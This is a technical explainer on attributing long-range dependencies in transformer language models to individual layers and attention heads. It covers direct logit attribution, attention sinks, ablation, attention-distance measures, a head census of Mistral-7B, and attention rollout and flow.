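# Attention Decomposition: Attributing Long-Range Dependencies to Layers and Heads in Transformers

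## How attention heads carry information across a text

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It reads a text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts the next one. Good predictions often depend on much earlier text. Suppose a story opens with "Mara hid the spare key in the cellar" and, a dozen pages later, the model has to continue "The spare key is still in the". The nearby text doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to use the opening sentence. Researchers call it a long-range dependency when a model's output at one position depends on information far back in the text. They have no agreed minimum distance, so a result about long-range dependencies is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold used.

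*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a transformer's feed-forward layers process information within a position, while its attention layers move information between positions. So if the word "cellar" influences a prediction 5,000 tokens later, attention carried that information forward. A large model computes attention separately in a thousand or more heads, which makes the information hard to trace. Attention decomposition splits this computation into parts to find which of them carried the information.

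### From tokens to logits

The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used 512 numbers per token; large models now use many thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which run side by side, and a feed-forward network.

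Each attention head and feed-forward network adds its output to the vector it receives rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream. Decomposition depends on this additive design because, at any depth, the residual stream equals the token's original vector plus everything that heads and feed-forward networks have added at that position so far. A head in layer 20 can use what a head in layer 5 added, because the earlier contribution stays in the sum unless another component cancels it.

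After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the residual stream at the current position with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The stored vector for token y is its output direction, u(y), and the dot product is the token's logit, or raw score. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

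### Inside one attention head

An attention head selects earlier positions and copies transformed information from them. It computes three vectors by multiplying the residual stream x at some position by a learned matrix. The query q(t) = W_Q x(t) encodes what would be relevant at the current position t. The key k(j) = W_K x(j) encodes the information about position j that the query is matched against, and the value v(j) = W_V x(j) holds the content the head copies if it selects j.

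The head scores each position by taking the dot product of q(t) with that position's key and dividing by the square root of the number of entries in the key. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores make softmax's gradients very small, which leaves little signal for training. Their keys had 64 entries, so they divided by 8. Softmax then converts the scores into attention weights a(t,j), which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 for each query. The table of these weights for all pairs of positions is the head's attention map.

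Half of that table is empty because a model that predicts the next token must not have access to it in advance. The causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. The dot product alone doesn't account for word order, so position has to be encoded separately. Vaswani and colleagues added a position-dependent pattern of sines and cosines to the token vectors, while many current models instead rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.

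The original transformer had eight heads per layer. Textbooks usually describe a layer as joining its heads' results end to end and multiplying the combined vector by one output matrix, W_O. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can instead split W_O into one block per head, multiply each head's result by its block, and add the products. The output is identical, which shows that the heads in a layer are independent and additive. In many current models, several heads share keys and values but keep their own queries and blocks of W_O, so the same decomposition works for them, as Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) note in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*.

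W_Q and W_K, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit, affect only the attention weights and so determine which positions the head reads from. W_V and W_O form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes, so two heads with the same attention map can write entirely different information.

### Splitting the output by source position

In the usual order of operations, a head averages the value vectors using its attention weights and multiplies the average by W_O. But multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then summing. So W_O can move inside the sum, and the head's output falls apart into one piece for each source position j:

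o(t,j) = a(t,j) × W_O v(j)

head output at t = sum of o(t,j) over all positions j ≤ t

attention output of the layer at t = sum of the head outputs over all heads

The final residual stream at position t is exactly the sum of the token's original vector, every feed-forward output at t, and every o(t,j) from every head in every layer. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, that sum has a little over five million attention terms at the 5,000th token.

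The term o(t,j) depends on more than positions t and j. Softmax divides by a total over all visible positions, so a change at a third position would also change a(t,j). Elhage and colleagues handle this with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record all attention weights, and run it again with the weights frozen at those values. The head's output is then linear in its input. The decomposition describes the run that took place and does not predict a run on a different text.

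### From a written vector to a predicted token

A piece o(t,j) is a vector with thousands of entries, and on its own it says little. Since a logit is a dot product with u(y), though, one can take the dot product of u(y) with each piece separately:

direct logit contribution of position j through the head = u(y) · o(t,j) = a(t,j) × [u(y) · W_O v(j)]

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call the method direct logit attribution in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and give versions for whole heads, single neurons and single source positions. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) uses the source-position version to study how models recall facts. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sums the contributions over whole spans to compare how much two parts of a prompt influence the next token.

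An invented example shows how much the attention weight and the contribution can differ. In the story about Mara, the model is at position 5,000, on the final "the". To keep the arithmetic simple, the residual stream in this example has only two entries, and the output directions are (2, 1) for "cellar" and (1, 0) for "attic". One head gives appreciable weight to four positions: a marker that opens the text, the distant "cellar", the recent "key", and the current token.

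| Token | Position | Score | Attention weight | W_O v(j) | Added to "cellar" | Added to "attic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opening marker | 1 | 2.64 | 0.70 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| cellar | 9 | 1.10 | 0.15 | (1.8, 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| key | 4,996 | 0.69 | 0.10 | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| the | 5,000 | 0.00 | 0.05 | (1.0, 0.4) | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| all four | | | 1.00 | | 0.99 | 0.44 |

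For the row "cellar", the dot product of (2, 1) with (1.8, 0.4) is 4.0, and 0.15 times 4.0 is 0.60. The opening marker takes 70% of the attention but adds only 0.07 to the logit for "cellar", the right answer, which is less than any other position adds. Raising all logits by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The marker raises "cellar" and "attic" equally and therefore contributes nothing to the difference between them. The head favours "cellar" over "attic" by 0.55, of which 0.33 comes from the distant word.

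*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed a correction that takes less computation, which is to multiply each raw attention weight by the length of the vector it moves. In this example, the results are 0.28 for "cellar", 0.11 for "key", 0.10 for the marker and 0.05 for "the". This corrects for the main source of error, the marker, because its vector is tiny. It still ranks the marker above "the" because it doesn't account for the vectors' directions.

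The direction of value vectors matters in real models too. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) measured how much each position contributes to the combined output vector of an attention layer, rather than to the logits, in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Attention weight alone explained 5.5% of the variance in contribution. Excluding the first token raised this to 44.9%, and multiplying the weight by the alignment between the value and the layer's output raised it to 83.4%. An attention map is therefore a rough guide to what a head moves from ordinary tokens, but is close to useless when the first token is included.

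### What the direct contribution leaves out

The method is called "direct" because it follows only one of the routes from the head to the logits, the one straight up the residual stream. Gema and colleagues list three sources of error.

The mildest complication is normalisation. Before computing logits, a transformer rescales the final residual stream by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so the logit is not strictly a sum of separate contributions. In the models studied, this factor is roughly the same for every head at a given step, so the ranking of heads within a step still holds, but the magnitudes of their contributions are less reliable.

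The remaining two errors come from later layers. A later head may read what an earlier head wrote and amplify it, cancel it or move it to another position, and a feed-forward network may transform it. Suppose a head in layer 5 writes "a room below ground" in a direction unrelated to u("cellar"), and a feed-forward network in layer 20 converts it into "cellar". The head's direct contribution is zero, even though the prediction depends completely on the head. Ferrando and colleagues distinguish such indirect effects from direct ones. Leaving out indirect effects also biases comparisons between layers, because late heads have fewer layers between them and the output, so their direct contributions tend to be larger whether or not they matter more.

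### Attention sinks

The opening marker in the example is an attention sink, a token that receives much attention but contributes little information. The term comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which compares two small models that differ only in whether every training text began with a dedicated sink token. The model trained with that token concentrated its surplus attention on it. The other model's predictions on long streams were stable only when it could still attend to several of the first tokens.

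*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives high attention but contributes disproportionately little. It reports that researchers often measure only attention, flagging any token whose total received weight is more than some large multiple of the average, such as 1,000 times. Because each query's weights sum to 1, the average total is also 1, so a threshold of 1,000 can detect sinks only in texts longer than 1,000 tokens.

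A common explanation for why training produces attention sinks starts from softmax. The weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the text matches the query, so the head has to put its attention somewhere. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows that the length of a head's output cannot exceed the weighted average of the lengths of its value vectors, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream at a position that attends mostly to a token with a very short value vector. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that, across a range of models, the sink's value vector was 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head. The first token suits this role because of the causal mask. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) observes, every later position can attend to it, but it never receives anything from other tokens through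 attention.

Although the sink contributes little information, it still affects predictions. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vectors towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, predictions got steadily worse. They should have stayed about as good if the sink only absorbed unneeded attention. The sink's vectors point slightly against those of other tokens, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose that this cancels the drift that builds up from many small, meaningless attention weights. That is plausible, but the experiment gives stronger evidence that shrinking the vectors harms predictions than it does for this explanation.

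### Taking a component away

An attention map shows which positions a head attends to, and the terms o(t,j) show what it writes, but arithmetic on a single run can't settle whether the model would behave differently without the head. In the toy example, the opening marker directly contributes only 0.07 to "cellar", yet removing it from the text triples the head's contribution, from 0.99 to about 3.07. This happens because softmax redistributes the marker's 0.70 among the other three positions, whose weights rise to 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

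Finding out how a model behaves without one of its parts requires an intervention. Ablation means removing or replacing a component's output, or part of the input, and measuring the effect on the model. Zero ablation simply replaces the output with zeros. But a head may write much the same vector on every text, and later layers may depend on that constant, so zeroing it can damage the model for reasons unrelated to the information under study. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zero ablation can push the network into states it never normally enters. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over a set of texts, which keeps the constant part and removes whatever was specific to the text being studied.

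Studies also differ in where they apply the replacement. Gema and colleagues use the term "mean ablation" for replacing the query with its average over 50 calibration examples while leaving the value and output matrices unchanged. The head still produces output, but the positions it attends to no longer depend on a query computed from the current text. This tests something slightly different from deleting the head's output, so the two procedures may give different results.

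Ablating a head also affects later layers, which compute their own queries, keys and values from the altered residual stream. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) compares full ablation, which lets all of these change, with a pattern-preserving version that first records every attention weight and then reuses those weights while the head is off. In the pattern-preserving version, later heads still copy altered content, but from the same positions as before. The two methods gave similar results in that study, but they could well diverge when the ablated head mainly influences where later heads attend.

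If performance drops when a head is removed, the model was using that head for something. Showing that the model used it to fetch distant text requires a control, such as a task that needs no fetching. If performance does not drop, the result is even weaker evidence about the head's role, because other components sometimes compensate for the missing head. Ferrando and colleagues discuss this behaviour as self-repair.

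### Distance in the map and dependence in the output

Large weights far from the diagonal of an attention map are not reliable evidence of long-range dependencies. In the example, the head's average attention distance at position 5,000 is 4,248 tokens, but 82% of that figure comes from the opening marker. Nearly all the rest comes from the useful word, which is almost as far away.

Heads that attend only to nearby tokens still matter, because successive layers can relay information across a long text. Vaswani and colleagues noted that ordinary attention connects any two positions in one step, whereas attention restricted to a neighbourhood of r tokens needs on the order of n/r steps to cross a text of length n. Each layer provides one step. If each layer reaches 1,000 tokens, five layers are enough to carry information about "cellar" to position 5,000, even though no head's attention map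 shows a distance above 1,000.

Elhage and colleagues describe mathematically how two attention heads can carry information in two hops. Say a head at position 2,500 puts a weight of 0.5 on position 9, and a head in a later layer, at position 5,000, puts a weight of 0.6 on position 2,500. Together they act like a single head at position 5,000 that puts a weight of 0.3 on position 9, plus any weight that comes through other intermediate positions. Elhage and colleagues call this combination a virtual attention head. Its attention map is the product of the two heads' attention maps, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices, so content gets through only if the second head reads the part of the residual stream that the first wrote to. Virtual heads made little difference to performance in the two-layer model they studied, but they suspected that larger models use them more. A model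 with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads and more than 500,000 possible virtual heads, one for each pair of heads in different layers.

Hops also complicate the decomposition. It attributes the term o(t,j) to position j, but above the first layer the residual stream at j already contains information that earlier heads moved there from other positions. A large contribution from position 2,500 might be information that originated at position 9. *DePass* (2025) handles this by splitting every vector into shares for each input token at the start and carrying the shares through all the layers. A head that attends to nearby positions can also matter by influencing where a later head attends, as in the copying mechanism called induction.

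To establish that a model's output depends on distant text, which an attention map alone cannot show, researchers change that text and see whether the prediction changes. The standard method is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. It hides a short fact, the needle, in a long unrelated text and then asks the model for it. The experimenter controls the needle's depth and the length of the text; the version that Gema and colleagues use has ten lengths between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens and ten depths for each. If the model answers correctly with the needle in place and fails without it, the output depends on text at a known distance. This result doesn't show how the information traveled, since one head may have fetched it directly or several may have relayed it. To look for retrieval heads, the heads that fetch needed information from distant text, researchers combine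 the test with ablation. When the question repeats words from the needle and the needle contains the answer verbatim, the model can answer by matching and copying. A question that shares no words with the needle requires the model to use what the passage means, which may rely on different heads.

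## Measuring how far each head looks

A needle-in-a-haystack test can show that a model used distant text, but not which heads attended to it. The simplest way to compare heads is to run the model over ordinary text, record every attention weight and compute how far back each head attends on average. Vig and Belinkov did this for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019). The model is tiny by current standards and the texts were single sentences, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest. But researchers still use the paper's two measures and run into the same problem with the first token.

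### Mean distance and entropy

When a head at position t attends to position j, the distance is t − j tokens. A head's mean distance averages this over a whole set of texts, with more weight for pairs that get more attention:

mean distance = sum of a(t,j) × (t − j), divided by the sum of a(t,j)

Both sums run over every text, every position t and every j ≤ t. Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention at one position:

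entropy at t = − sum of a(t,j) × log a(t,j) over all j ≤ t

Entropy is zero when one token gets all the attention, and log n when n tokens get equal shares.

Vig and Belinkov computed both measures on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, drawn from a collection whose sentences averaged 27.7 tokens. They excluded attention to the first token of each sentence, which received 57% of all attention and more than 97% in some heads. They called this null attention; today most researchers would call the first token an attention sink.

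Mean distance varied between heads with a standard deviation of 3.6 tokens, and heads in the same layer could differ widely. It was greatest in the deepest layers, which Vig and Belinkov took as confirmation that these layers capture longer-distance relationships. Heads with short distances put more of their attention on grammatically related words, which were 3.89 tokens apart on average. Distance also rose with entropy (correlation 0.61), but some of that is automatic, because a head that spreads its attention evenly over a 28-token sentence has a mean distance of almost 7 tokens regardless of the sentence's content.

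The most interesting head, layer 5 head 1, didn't fit this trend. It had the highest mean distance of all 144 heads, 14.2 tokens, and one of the lowest entropies, 0.41. With natural logarithms, that entropy is equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 1.5 tokens. The head attended to individual words in repeated phrases, which often lie far apart. Because the calculation leaves out the first token, the mean distance mostly reflects what the head does when a phrase repeats, rather than how often phrases repeat.

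### Why a mean can mislead

Heads with the same mean distance can do completely different things. Here are three invented heads, each with a mean of 100 tokens:

| Head | Where its attention goes | Mean distance | Entropy | Share beyond 64 tokens | Share beyond 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all on the token 100 back | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0.9 on the previous token, 0.1 on the token 991 back | 100 | 0.33 | 10% | 10% |
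| C | evenly over the current token and the 200 before it | 100 | 5.30 | 68% | 0% |

Only head B attends to very distant tokens, and it gives them a tenth of its attention weight. Entropy distinguishes C from the other two heads but does little to distinguish A from B, because it ignores distance. The share of attention beyond a distance threshold is more informative, but the ranking depends on the threshold. A ranks first at 64 tokens and B ranks first at 500.

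As in the story about Mara, a sink at the start of the text inflates the mean distance, and the inflation grows with position. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token and the rest to tokens that are 5 back on average, its mean distance is 121 tokens at position 200 and 1,201 at position 2,000, although the head behaves the same way at both positions. Such weights are realistic. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, went to the first token of a typical prompt. Sinks were also stronger in the larger Llama 3.1 models, so comparing raw mean distances across model sizes would partly measure differences in sink strength.

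Sinks increase a head's measured distance but lower its entropy. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens has an entropy of 4.61, but if 90% of that attention moves to a sink, the entropy drops to 0.79. A head that mostly attends to a sink therefore combines long distance with low entropy, as layer 5 head 1 did. Such heads may do very little, so a ranking by raw distance could easily put the least useful heads at the top. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) scores heads by their average attention to the opening marker and reports that ablating the high-scoring heads consistently had minimal impact.

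Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, ran into the problem when they averaged attention over all heads at distances of 5 to 100 tokens in several small models. In the three models they compared in most detail, the average weight at 80 tokens was 82% to 92% lower than at 5 tokens. At 100 tokens it rose sharply, and in LLaMA-3.2-1B it reached 3.7 times the weight at 5 tokens. Their sampling scheme caused the increase by letting the first token of the text fall exactly 100 positions back, so they dropped that distance from the analysis.

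A head can change its behaviour from one query to the next, and removing sinks doesn't solve this problem. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. Its distance is therefore either 1 or the whole length of the text so far, and the average describes neither case.

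Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, measured how common such switching is. They counted a head as local for a query if at least 60% of its attention fell on the first 16 and latest 112 tokens. Some heads were local for more than 95% of queries and some for less than half, while the rest switched between local and non-local. On RULER, a set of long-text tasks, they could restrict about 70% of the heads in Llama 3-8B to those 128 tokens using a fixed list of heads. When they chose the heads separately for each query, they could restrict about 90% at the same performance.

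A head's mean distance also depends partly on the texts used to measure it, including the task they pose. Donhauser and colleagues kept a long text but replaced the question with a request that didn't require the text, which was to describe language models in a few sentences. Nearly all heads after the first layer then became local. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) uses entropy to draw a similar distinction between "rigid" heads, whose entropy stays close to zero on every query, and "dynamic" heads, whose entropy varies.

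### Checking distance rankings by ablation

Mean distance is crude, but it has some use. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (Jeon and Ham, 2026) applied it to diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps and can attend both backwards and forwards. The paper ranked the heads by mean distance for each of 700 samples, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.94. Averages over whole samples can be this stable even if how far a head looks changes from query to query.

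Jeon and Ham then zeroed the outputs of either the 25% of heads in each layer with the longest mean distance or the 25% with the shortest. The test documents had masked words in the middle and the evidence for them at varying distances on both sides. In LLaDA-8B, removing the long-distance heads lowered accuracy much more than removing the short-distance heads, and the gap widened as the evidence moved farther away. That widening would have no obvious explanation if the long-distance heads were simply more important in general.

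Distance rankings work less well when many heads change at once. In *BOSCH*, Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026) tested, among other methods, ranking heads by the share of their attention that falls nearby. They limited the most local heads in Qwen3 models to the latest 1,024 tokens and ran needle-in-a-haystack tests. The 8B model scored 99.1 with all heads intact, 95.8 with a quarter limited, 84.4 with half and 22.6 with three quarters.

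Some loss is unavoidable when three quarters of the heads can't attend to distant text, but Ghaddar and colleagues' own method, which searches for a good set of heads by testing candidates on the task, still scored 72.7. That comparison favors the search, because it selected heads on similar needle tests. On LongBench, a more varied set of tasks, the gap was smaller, at 31.6 against 26.0, and the intact model scored 57.1. Ghaddar and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call entanglement, meaning that limiting some heads changes how the others behave, so a ranking from the intact model no longer holds.

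Averaging over a whole model loses even more information. Dangal and Shakya compared how steeply attention fell with distance in each model with how well the model picked out one of four similar facts. Steepness didn't predict accuracy, and model capacity mattered more. This isn't very surprising, since an average over every head can miss the few that retrieve the right fact.

### A census of the heads in Mistral-7B

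*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) replaces the single average with a breakdown of where attention goes for each of the 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, an open model. Oskin ran the model on 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from four Project Gutenberg novels and recorded attention for 102,400 queries.

Oskin first excluded the sinks, defined broadly as the opening marker, the first 64 positions of each window, all newlines, and any token that received more than 5% of the window's attention. These tokens received 59.8% of the raw attention overall, ranging from 35–39% in layers 0 and 13 to 84% in layer 2. Cunningham and Muça Cirone use a narrower test that counts only tokens whose vectors point in almost the same direction as the opening marker's. Oskin's broad definition is safer for measuring distance, but it also discards any genuine use of the first 64 tokens.

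One experiment supports not counting attention to sinks as reading. Oskin took the attention that a head gave to sinks and spread it evenly over the most recent 64 tokens. In the two layers tested, 0 and 8, this damaged predictions more than switching the head off. Moving attention from a sink, where it does little harm, to ordinary words adds noise.

Oskin sorted the remaining attention into twelve operations according to how the attended token relates to the current one (the table of results splits them into thirteen rows):

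- Five cover nearby text: the current token itself, the previous token, and the tokens 2–8, 9–16 and 17–64 back.
- Copy targets are an earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token just before that occurrence.
- Induction targets are tokens that follow the last occurrence of the current token, or of a similar internal state.
- Structural targets are sentence and paragraph starts, numbers and formatting, and matching quotes or brackets.
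- Far content means content words 65 or more tokens back.

Function words such as articles, at the same distance, match none of the twelve and make up the remainder. Grouped together, the shares are:

| Where the attention goes | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
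| Copy and induction targets | 5.9% |
| Structural targets | 5.8% |

Sinks hold about 60% of the raw attention, so the 18.4% of non-sink attention that goes to far content is only about 7% of the total. Oskin thinks attention to distant function words is similar to sink attention, in that it goes to tokens that add nothing useful at the current position. Most of the attention to distant function words comes from heads in layer 0.

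The far-content share stays at 18–19% in every group of layers. Vig and Belinkov found instead that the deepest layers reach farthest, but the two studies use very different models and measure different ranges, since a 28-token sentence contains nothing 65 tokens back.

Individual heads mix several operations. In the median head, the operation with the largest share of non-sink attention accounts for just 23% of it. Far content has the largest share in 490 heads, more than any other operation, but this does not mean Mistral-7B has 490 long-range heads, since Oskin classes 1,005 of the 1,024 heads as diffuse. How specialised a head appears depends partly on how finely its attention is divided. Heads look more specialised when the operations are merged into four broad families, with 191 almost purely local and 674 that mix local attention with distant content and function words.

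### Which distant attention helps predict the next token

The census measures how much attention goes to distant words, but not whether that attention is useful. To study this, Oskin tested whether knowing where certain heads attend makes it easier to forecast the model's next prediction.

For each of the largest operations, Oskin built a simple copying rule from the 16 heads that carried most of the operation's attention. The rule finds an earlier occurrence of the current token in the passage the heads attend to and predicts the token that followed it. In one of the novels, the text reaches "said the" and the heads attend to an earlier "said my convict to the sergeant", so the rule predicts "sergeant". A second version of the rule predicts the token right after the attended passage.

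Oskin added each rule to a fixed forecaster that used only the words of the text and measured how much more often the combination matched the model's top prediction. Oskin chose the heads on one half of the novels and scored them on the other, then swapped the halves, to avoid picking heads that happened to suit the test passages.

| Source of the guess | Gain in matches, percentage points (two directions) |
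|---|---|
| Heads for the current token, the previous token or 9–16 back | at most 0.08 |
| Heads for 17–64 back | 0.29 / 0.27 |
| Heads for distant function words | 0.14 / 0.06 |
| Sixteen "reader heads" for distant content | 1.56 / 1.60 |
| Latest occurrence of the current token, ignoring attention | 0.59 / 0.74 |
| Best rule that chooses an occurrence from the text alone | 0.96 |

Only the reader heads do better than the rules that ignore attention. Thirteen of the sixteen were found in both halves of the novels, and all thirteen are in layers 15 to 22. This test therefore identifies far fewer heads than the 490 that put far content first.

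The rule gained 1.6 points even though it made a guess at only 20% of positions in one direction and 10% in the other. Those guesses matched the model's top prediction 47% and 62% of the time, respectively. The best rule based only on text matching recovers more than half of this gain. Adding the reader heads to that rule gains another 0.9 points, so their choice of passage carries information that the matching rule lacks. When the heads were right and a rule based on the longest matching phrase was wrong, about four in five of the passages shared no preceding word with the current text. They typically came from the same scene or concerned the same person.

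When phrases repeat, the reader heads behave rather like GPT-2's layer 5 head 1. All thirteen attend more strongly after a longer match. In layer 18 head 0, the token after a one-word match gets about 21 times the head's average attention at that distance, and the token after a two-word match gets about 176 times.

Oskin identifies the reader heads with the retrieval heads that earlier researchers found by scoring how often a head copies from a needle. Oskin did not ablate the reader heads, so the evidence is weaker than this identification might suggest.

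"Far" here means only 65 or more tokens back in a 2,048-token window, which can be as little as a few sentences, and Oskin notes that the shares depend on the window's length. Even the reader heads often copy from closer than 65 tokens. Where they did better than the longest-match rule, the median distance to the chosen passage was 72 tokens in one direction of the test and 127 in the other. A tenth of the passages were within 13 tokens in the first direction and within 17 in the second.

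Only layer-level evidence links the thirteen stable heads to reading over much longer distances. In 16 trials with a needle placed far back in a 128,000-token text, attention to the distant tokens peaked at layer 15, at the edge of the range of layers that contains these heads. Each layer of Mistral-7B has 32 heads, and Oskin did not measure whether the stable ones were responsible.

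## Tracing attention through several layers

Oskin's census classifies attention by the word at the attended position, and a head's mean distance is measured back to that position. Both measures are accurate in the first layer, where each position holds only its own token. In later layers, a head that attends to a word like "convict" may be picking up information that earlier heads moved there from another page. Finding the input token behind a prediction therefore means tracing attention back through every earlier layer.

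Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention through several layers, attention rollout and attention flow. They trained a small model to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural after an opening such as "the key to the cabinets". The model was right 96% of the time, yet in the examples they plotted, its attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer. They suggest that positions in deeper layers may all carry similar information, so it would matter little which one a head attends to. Researchers still use rollout and flow as baselines, although both do poorly on current language models, largely because of assumptions built into their definitions.

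### Rollout and flow

Both methods first average the attention maps of all heads in a layer into a single matrix W. A position also keeps its previous content through the residual stream, so Abnar and Zuidema mix W in equal parts with the identity matrix I, in which every position attends only to itself:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

The matrices form a graph with a node for each position in each layer. A(t,j) is the weight of the edge from position j in one layer to position t in the next. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path from an input token to the position of interest, then adds up the paths. In a model with L layers, matrix multiplication does this for all tokens at once:

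rollout = A(L) × A(L−1) × … × A(1)

This extends Elhage and colleagues' virtual attention heads to whole layers, but without checking whether the later heads read what the earlier ones wrote.

Flow treats the edge weights as capacities and computes the largest amount that could pass from an input token to the position of interest. A single path can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity edge allows, and paths that share an edge must split its capacity.

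A relay with three tokens and two layers shows the difference. In layer 1, token 2 attends only to token 1, and each other token attends to itself. In layer 2, token 3 attends only to token 2. In the story about Mara, token 1 would be "cellar", token 3 the final "the", and token 2 some word in between. After the residual mix, both edges on the route from token 1 to token 3 have weight 0.5.

| Input token | Raw attention from token 3 in layer 2 | Rollout | Flow |
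|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The map of layer 2 gives token 1 a score of 0. Rollout gives it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and flow gives it 0.5, the capacity of the narrowest edge, although neither hop spans the full distance. Unlike rollout scores, which always sum to 1, flow scores don't, because each is computed as if the whole network were available to that token alone. In this example, flow can't rank the tokens at all.

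Flow is also slow to compute. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that its running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so going from 200 tokens to 5,000 multiplies the running time by about 390,000.

### Early results

The verb model had 6 layers of 8 heads and no causal mask. To measure how much each word mattered, Abnar and Zuidema replaced the words one at a time with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They then computed the rank correlation between these changes and each method's scores on 2,000 test sentences:

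| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout (0.71) and flow (0.70) score much higher than raw attention (0.29), but raw attention in the first layer already scores 0.69. This fits the explanation, since no mixing has happened before the first layer. It also means that tracing attention through six layers barely improved on using the first layer's raw attention.

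The methods did much worse on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, which reads text in both directions. On a sentiment task, the last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. This test used only 100 samples and compared the scores with input gradients, which measure sensitivity to tiny changes in a token's vector, rather than with the effect of removing words. The verb model's correlations with gradients were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61, so the drop is large even on the same measure.

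Rollout also does poorly in removal tests on pretrained models. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, deleted the words that each method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. Their tests used BERT and included subject-verb agreement, the task on which rollout had looked good. Deleting the words rollout ranked highest lowered the probability by 0.108 on average, compared with 0.284 for a simple gradient method. Rollout's earlier success seems to have depended on the use of a small model trained for the task.

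### The pull of early tokens

Abnar and Zuidema warned that in a model with a causal mask, both methods would favour early tokens unless corrected for how many positions each token can see. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) tested the uncorrected versions on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models, using 576 prompts of at most 307 tokens. In most prompts, the model had to look up a letter in a list of records, and the rest were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. For each prompt, they replaced 12 tokens one at a time with others of the same kind and measured how much each replacement changed the model's preference for the answer.

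In 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest, regardless of the prompt's content. Rollout followed token order less strictly, but its correlation with the measured effects averaged only 0.32 on the Wikipedia questions, 0.23 on simple lookups and −0.03 on two-step lookups.

The problem with rollout is the number of paths. In a model with 28 layers, there are 28 paths from the previous token to the current one, but about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back, because a path can stop at any position in between, in any layer. Most of these paths are very weak, but rollout adds them all up.

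Flow has a different problem. A token's flow can't exceed the total weight that the answer position gives, in the last layer, to that token and everything after it. This limit is never lower for an earlier token than for a later one. In one of the Qwen3 models, flow exactly equalled this limit, so the attention maps of the other 27 layers didn't affect the scores.

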